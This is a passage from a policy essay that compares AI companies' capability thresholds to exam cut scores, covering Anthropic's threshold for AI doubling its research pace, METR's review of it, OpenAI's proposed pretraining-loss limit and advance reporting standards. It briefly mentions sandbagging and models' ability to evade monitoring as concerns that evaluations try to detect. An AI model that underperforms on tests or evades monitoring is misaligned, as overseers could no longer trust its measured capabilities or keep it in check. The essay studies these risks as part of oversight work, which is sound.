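Anthropic (2026) conceded part of this in February, when it wrote that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of that ambiguity came from poor evidence, but some came from the wording. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old pace. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, yet progress is no faster than before. Until July 2026, two careful people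 at Anthropic could have agreed on these facts and disagreed about whether the company had crossed its threshold. Anthropic then ruled that such a case would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend does not indicate that progress is about to accelerate sharply. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That revision shows that a company can reduce vagueness without new data. Anthropic has done the same in its threshold for novel weapons. Footnotes explain that a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and that "a small number" of specialists means hundreds.

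A company could avoid vague words by setting a limit on something it can measure exactly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks to using loss as a limit, including that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A limit on loss would be easy to apply, but it would be less directly related to the danger than a vague description of an attack. Pachocki seems to allow for this, since he wanted to combine loss with other measurements.

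Vague wording also makes a threshold underdetermined, because several readings are equally defensible. This does more harm if a company chooses its reading after seeing the results, because it can then pick one that allows the release.

### Tests that may not measure the capability

Even when a company has described a capability precisely, its proxy tests can fail to measure it. Anthropic's experience with biology is the clearest evidence. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model that knows the biology may still be unable to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

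A test can be useful for years because it clears weak models, then become much less informative once models are strong enough to pass it. Suppose that 99 percent of dangerous models would pass a quick biology test, and so would 80 percent of harmless ones. If a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model is dangerous, a failure lowers that to about 2 percent, while a pass raises it only to about 35 percent.

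When no test can show that a model is below a capability threshold, the company can either add safeguards and risk treating the model as over the threshold when it isn't, or wait for proof and risk missing a crossing. Anthropic says it has added safeguards in such cases. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened security with Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a crossing.

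AI models may also do worse in a test than they would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. School tests mostly avoid this problem because pupils want to pass and so rarely hide what they know. OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging, or else for a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored, which is also a matter of judgment.

The complaint that AI capability thresholds lack a principled basis mainly shows that they rest on judgment, as every cut score does. It would become a charge of capriciousness if a company relied on a reassuring score from a test it had good reason to distrust.

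### Companies that judge their own models

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether it is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Each company therefore sets its own thresholds, judges its own models against them, and stands to lose money if a model fails.

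Outside checks are limited. Anthropic promises an external review of a risk report if the report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company can thus avoid this review by concluding that the model has not crossed the threshold, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. This check has the same weakness as Cizek's definition of standard setting, which a panel can satisfy while choosing a bad number.

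A conflict of interest doesn't prove that the judgments are wrong. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that both companies have recently decided against their short-term interest, OpenAI about Astra and Anthropic about its threshold for automated research, which it said in November 2026 it had met. But outsiders would find it hard to spot a case in which a company had quietly decided in favor of its short-term interest.

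In the terms used for cut scores, this is a complaint about standing, which neither better tests nor clearer wording would answer. A capability threshold formally binds only the company that adopts it, while the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set limits on risk. Anthropic largely agrees, writing that third parties should probably determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

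### Why companies use capability thresholds anyway

None of these complaints shows that anyone picked a threshold on a whim. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe, beyond what people could already cause with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria give OpenAI reasons not to track most capabilities, and they depend less on the tastes of whoever applies them than the "liberal guy's" two-thirds did.

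The comparison with existing tools also avoids a version of the sorites paradox. Suppose each new model helps a novice 10 percent more than the last. If a company compares each model only with its predecessor, no step looks significant, although after ten models the help has grown to 2.6 times what it was. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its biology threshold with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. The choice of either year is somewhat arbitrary, but there is a principled reason to fix one, since a fixed baseline lets a company detect the cumulative increase.

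The main reason not to use risk thresholds directly is that nobody can estimate the risk well. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack. If 20 groups a year would attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 5 in 100,000. If only 2 groups would try, the limit is 50 in 100,000, and if 200 would, it is 0.5 in 100,000. A hundredfold uncertainty about the number of attackers therefore makes the limit on the model's capability equally uncertain. A company can at least test what its model does, but it has no comparable way to measure how many groups would attempt an attack.

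The 1 in 1,000 figure would also come from judgment, just as van der Linden's decision theory needed someone else to supply the standard. But that judgment would be more useful to argue about, because members of the public can have a view on how much risk they will accept and usually can't have one on zero-day exploits. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies state risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This compromise seems right, because even a rough limit on risk would give a company some reason to prefer a doubling to a fivefold speedup.

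Google DeepMind (2025) moved a little in this direction by describing its assessments as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An explicit decision about each model is better than an unspoken one, but a limit announced beforehand would be harder to relax. The company's tracked levels also help. If safeguards increase in several steps, the exact position of any one threshold matters less, and a model just below the critical level still gets some safeguards.

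Anthropic also defends its thresholds by pointing to their effects. It reports that they led it to build better filters, which it put into use in May 2025, much as defenders of minimum competency tests hoped that tests would make pupils work harder. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and it concedes that this mostly didn't happen. Ambiguity did less damage inside the company, which could take precautions anyway, but a company that isn't sure whether it has crossed its own threshold has a weak case for asking others to respond.

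Both companies now put more weight on arguments for safety than on fixed lists of responses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for going beyond the current framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A rule that applies to every such run doesn't need a capability threshold, although someone still has to decide which runs count as frontier runs and how convincing the argument must be.

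## Testing recent AI thresholds against the lessons of the dispute

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of its progress. Later that month, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits on pretraining loss, and in December Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic. It is too early to judge either step by its results, but the five questions for a cut score already apply because they concern how people choose a line.

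### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy lets the company act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. The policy also distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. Employees who answered informal polls in October estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The rate at which Anthropic's models improved rose by far less than that. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

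In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from an employee survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

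By August, the estimated speedup was close to the threshold. The public version of the next risk report put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

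METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Shepard made the same point about examinees just above and just below a cut score. Nobody could measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, but the public wording put the company clearly below two.

METR reviewed the risk report as part of a longer assessment inside the company, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't have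 been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing details that could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but not what the evidence was.

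Anthropic announced its own verdict in an amended prospectus on November 10. In a passage that Zinner quotes, it said it based the verdict on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, not on the performance of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

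These statements are compatible, because one model's test results can't show the pace of improvement across a series of models, just as one pupil's exam can't show whether a school is improving faster than before. But someone who read only the system card would probably have concluded that Anthropic was still below its threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

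A company that acts on expected progress is less likely to miss a threshold crossing than one that waits for confirmation. If it takes six months of results to confirm that the pace has doubled, the company will already have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than past scores, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the things METR couldn't describe.

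### Twice as fast by which measure, and since when

Anthropic's threshold is the kind of standard Glass preferred, because it concerns change instead of level. It limits how much faster than before an AI system's successors may arrive, not how capable the system may become.

METR's results support Glass's view that people can agree on the direction of change. METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. In the main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. All the estimates are above 1, which means progress sped up, but they don't settle whether its pace doubled.

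Glass admitted that someone who judges by change still has to say how much change is too much. Anthropic set its threshold at a factor of 2, which is in the middle of the range that METR considered possible, so the evidence doesn't clearly show whether the threshold was crossed. It would have been clear enough for a threshold of 1.05 or 4. New York's police exam had a similar problem, because 29 percent of its applicants were within 2 points of the pass mark.

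Some of the uncertainty comes from the scale. People can say that a model is better than its predecessor just by ranking the two, but to say that progress is twice as fast, they also need to know that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130, so the pace doubles from 10 points a year to 20. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the scale implies, a corrected scale might put the same models at 100, 110 and 121. The ranking would be the same, but the pace would have risen by only 10 percent.

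AECI has this weakness. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group that designed the original index, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method used in educational testing to estimate question difficulty and examinee ability together. METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 partly because it tried different assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Glass's preference for judging by change therefore helps less than it seems to, because measuring a change in pace takes a better scale than noticing an improvement.

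The baseline matters too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began to release reasoning models. Almost all of METR's baseline period, which starts in March 2024, therefore falls after that acceleration. If Anthropic had followed the industry's pattern, doubling the pace of 2024 and 2025 would mean nearly four times the pace of the two years before (2 × 1.9 = 3.8). Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem by requiring a comparison with its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI.

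A baseline can also be too low. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, an ordinary pace afterward would look like an acceleration. When METR included every developer's models in the analysis, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

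In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. METR's own researchers had leaned toward the opposite conclusion for July. The judgments concern different months, so they don't directly conflict, but they show how much room for interpretation the wording and the data leave reasonable readers.

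### A limit on pretraining loss

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39. If it always gives 1/2, the loss is about 0.69. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of the training data. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another way to express the average loss, and it is 4 for a model that always gives 1/4 and 2 for one that always gives 1/2.

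Pachocki published the losses of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

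Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss has also remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get most of the questions right.

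The gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, Kaplan's first objection to it, can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. If the aim was to hold back the most capable models, stopping GPT-4.5 would have been a false alarm and allowing o3 would have been a missed crossing. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also scored differently (130, 133 and 140) despite having almost the same loss.

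His second objection is that developers can move the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing it, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. Subtler versions would be harder to catch, and sometimes it may be unclear whether an unusual choice of training data is a trick at all.

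Kaplan also worried that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues expect that if companies did so, capabilities would jump once a company relaxed or broke the limit. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because a delay has value even if companies quickly make up some of the lost progress.

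Kaplan wants companies to track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than rely on loss alone. This is sensible, but it raises the same difficulty as Block's mastery experiment, where achievement and attitude peaked at different mastery levels. If a new model is more capable than the last but easier to monitor, somebody has to decide how much added capability to accept in return for easier monitoring.

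### Where the number for a limit would come from

A sharp corner in a curve, of the kind that Glass found persuasive, would help justify a threshold. OpenAI's graph bends at February 2026, when loss began to fall faster, but the bend doesn't mark a level of loss at which models become more dangerous. The change in pace may not be real either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspected the shape was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

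Researchers could try to link levels of loss to particular dangers, so that a company could say, for example, that models below a certain loss can usually find serious security flaws. Nobody has yet done this in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Reinforcement learning makes the task harder, because GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including that loss is detached from evaluations people can act on.

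That leaves convention. Larsen and colleagues analyze a simple version of the proposal, in which companies spend at least a few months training no model with a lower loss than their current models. Today's loss has no special significance in this proposal. They think that alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate, so they care more that companies stop soon than exactly where they stop. In Vermeule's terms, they have a strong second-order reason to draw a line but a weak first-order reason to draw this particular one. Keeping the status quo is one way he suggests to choose a line in that case.

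The choice of convention still favors some companies over others. Each company measures loss on its own text, so a loss of 0.9 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same as 0.9 at Anthropic. If each company stopped at its own current level, the leader would keep its lead. If they all measured loss on a shared dataset, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build fairly easily, one common limit would let weaker companies catch up. That could be fairer, or it could defeat the limit's purpose by encouraging them to train faster.

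### The five questions, answered for both lines

1. Does the purpose need a line? A limit on loss does, because a company either trains the next model or waits. Anthropic's threshold needs one less obviously. The measures that the policy attaches to it include recording critical development work, ambitious security research and regular reports. All of these could expand as the pace rises, and Anthropic could publish its pace every quarter without declaring any level too fast. The best argument for a line is that the company could otherwise put off the expensive measures indefinitely. In its November filing it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, so the line hadn't yet triggered much that the public could see.

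2. Did someone define the standard before choosing the number? Anthropic described its threshold without naming a test, as two years' progress in one. But the worry behind it is that AI research will outrun human oversight, and the policy's factor of 2 doesn't come from an account of what oversight has to achieve. It could. Suppose people need eight weeks to examine a new model properly, and must finish before its successor arrives. If a generation used to take 20 weeks, oversight could keep up until the pace was 2.5 times as fast. Pachocki's proposal does name the right kind of standard, an ability to understand and monitor AI, but it refers only to "a certain concrete milestone". Until someone specifies the milestone, nobody can say when companies may cross the limit.

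3. Do the reasons exclude clearly higher and clearly lower points? For Anthropic they do. In 2024 the industry's pace nearly doubled, and Epoch AI attributes this mainly to reasoning models. A threshold of 1.2 would often sound the alarm over such ordinary breakthroughs, and even 2 would be risky if the policy didn't also ask about automation. A threshold of 10 would leave two weeks between generations that used to take 20. The reasons don't favor 2 over 1.5 or 2.5. A limit on loss has much looser bounds. Setting it at GPT-3.5's level would outlaw models that people already use every day, and setting it far below anything companies could reach would restrict nobody.

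4. Were the judges qualified and independent, and did anyone report their disagreement? METR comes out well on qualifications and on reporting its disagreements. It lives on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also noted that criticizing redactions might cost it access in the future. But METR only advised. Anthropic made the determination, controlled what the public could read, and dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusion on it. The proposal on loss has no judge yet, since, as Larsen and colleagues point out, Pachocki didn't name one.

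5. Did the authority fix the line before it saw the results, and move it only for reasons it stated? Anthropic kept the factor of 2. It did narrow what counts as a doubling in July 2026, in the same month as the models for which METR later calculated a factor of 1.97. It explained the change, and the explanation is reasonable, but a company that is so close to its own line should expect people to ask about the timing. For a limit on loss, the timing can't be perfect, because every company already knows its own figures. OpenAI's graph includes an internal model that it hasn't released. A company in that position could propose a limit that it knows its next model won't reach, though there is no sign that OpenAI did.

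Anthropic's threshold is therefore fairly defensible as a rough line, though the reasons behind it don't determine an exact value. They do rule out much of the scale, and outsiders with real access had a chance to disagree. The proposal on loss suggests a good measure but still lacks a standard, a number and a judge.

### Why AI makes judged lines harder to defend

A licensing board can look at how past candidates turned out, and SEPTA could check its running test against job standards. AI developers have almost no evidence of this kind, because the outcomes they fear haven't happened. None of the 13 models in OpenAI's graph caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about where danger begins. If each had carried a 20 percent chance of causing one, all 13 would still have avoided it about 5 times in 100. Past results are also a poorer guide for AI than for nursing, because later models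 are much stronger than earlier ones, while next year's nurses will resemble this year's.

The harm from the two kinds of error also differs more than in most exams. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a decision with serious risks, while one that is too strict restricts useful models and makes people less willing to trust the next alarm. If a missed crossing is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act as if the model has crossed the threshold whenever the probability that it has is above 1/(1 + k). The same reasoning applies when a board decides whether to pass a candidate.

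| Harm of a missed crossing compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability of a crossing is above |
| --- | --- |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 25% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

This affects how to read METR's finding about July. The researchers thought a crossing plausible but leaned against it. If that meant a probability of about 30 percent, a company should have acted as though it had crossed the line as long as a missed crossing was more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. It probably was, because a false alarm at this threshold mostly means more monitoring, more security work and an extra report or two. For a limit that halts training, a false alarm does much more harm, so the probability needed to justify acting would be higher. A developer may therefore do better to ask its experts how probable a crossing is and have somebody else judge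 the harms.

An outside party matters because the developer gains or loses from the verdict. Dentists on a licensing board may have a similar conflict, but an AI developer also builds the model being tested, writes the test and owns the results. It isn't always obvious which verdict would benefit the developer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the first filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. A doubled pace is then a selling point for investors as well as a warning to regulators. That makes it harder to treat a developer's admission that it has reached a threshold as proof of candor, or its denial as proof of concealment.

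Measurement may also get worse just when it matters most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A school that finds its test too easy can write a harder one and try it on last year's pupils. AI developers can do this too, but writing tasks that a strong model fails takes time, and faster progress leaves less of it.

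### Deciding in advance what a score would show

This gives outsiders a reason to want a developer to write down how it will interpret the evidence before the evidence arrives, though it doesn't require the developer to find the one correct threshold. Gekker and colleagues argue that people should agree on a capability threshold when they design an evaluation, not debate it while they assess the results. They ask that a threshold be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to a particular threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's doubling threshold does fairly well on correspondence to a threat but did badly on expert agreement, at least over the summer.

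McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned the idea into a reporting standard, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to AI self-improvement. Among other things, it asks whether a developer's report states:

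- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, if any would;
- what evidence would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the developer registered this in advance;
- how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release;
- any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

Ruling a capability in may need a different cut score from ruling it out, and the words "if any would" allow for a test that can do only one of these. For example, if most models pass a quick biology test whether or not they are dangerous, a fail can rule a capability out, but a pass can't rule it in. If the developer writes this down beforehand, readers can later check that it had always planned to treat a fail as decisive and a pass as meaningless.

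Under this approach, Anthropic might have announced in July that it would treat a doubling as ruled in if the whole 95 percent interval for AECI was above 2, and ruled out if the whole interval was below 2. METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, would have met neither condition. The announcement would therefore have needed a third rule, for undecided results, and that rule would have determined the outcome. It could have counted an undecided result as crossing the threshold, which would start the safeguards, or as not crossing it, which would let the company carry on until the evidence improved. Members of the public can't say much about the right interval for AECI, but they can have a view on who should bear the risk while the experts are unsure.

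McCaslin and colleagues set out to improve how tests are reported, not the tests themselves, so a developer could satisfy every item they list with a rule-out score that is far too generous. Fixed scores can also become outdated, which is partly why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024. Keeping a score after the tests have changed would be no better than New York's use of 65 as the passing score for every physics exam. A company can avoid this by setting the scores separately for each model, shortly before it runs the tests, and by publishing its reasons whenever it changes one.

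Secrecy is harder to deal with. STREAM allows a developer to leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this, and METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. The rules for interpreting evidence are less sensitive than the evidence itself. Anthropic could have kept its training data, forecasts and algorithmic progress confidential and still told the public in July what METR would have to find for the company to declare the threshold crossed.
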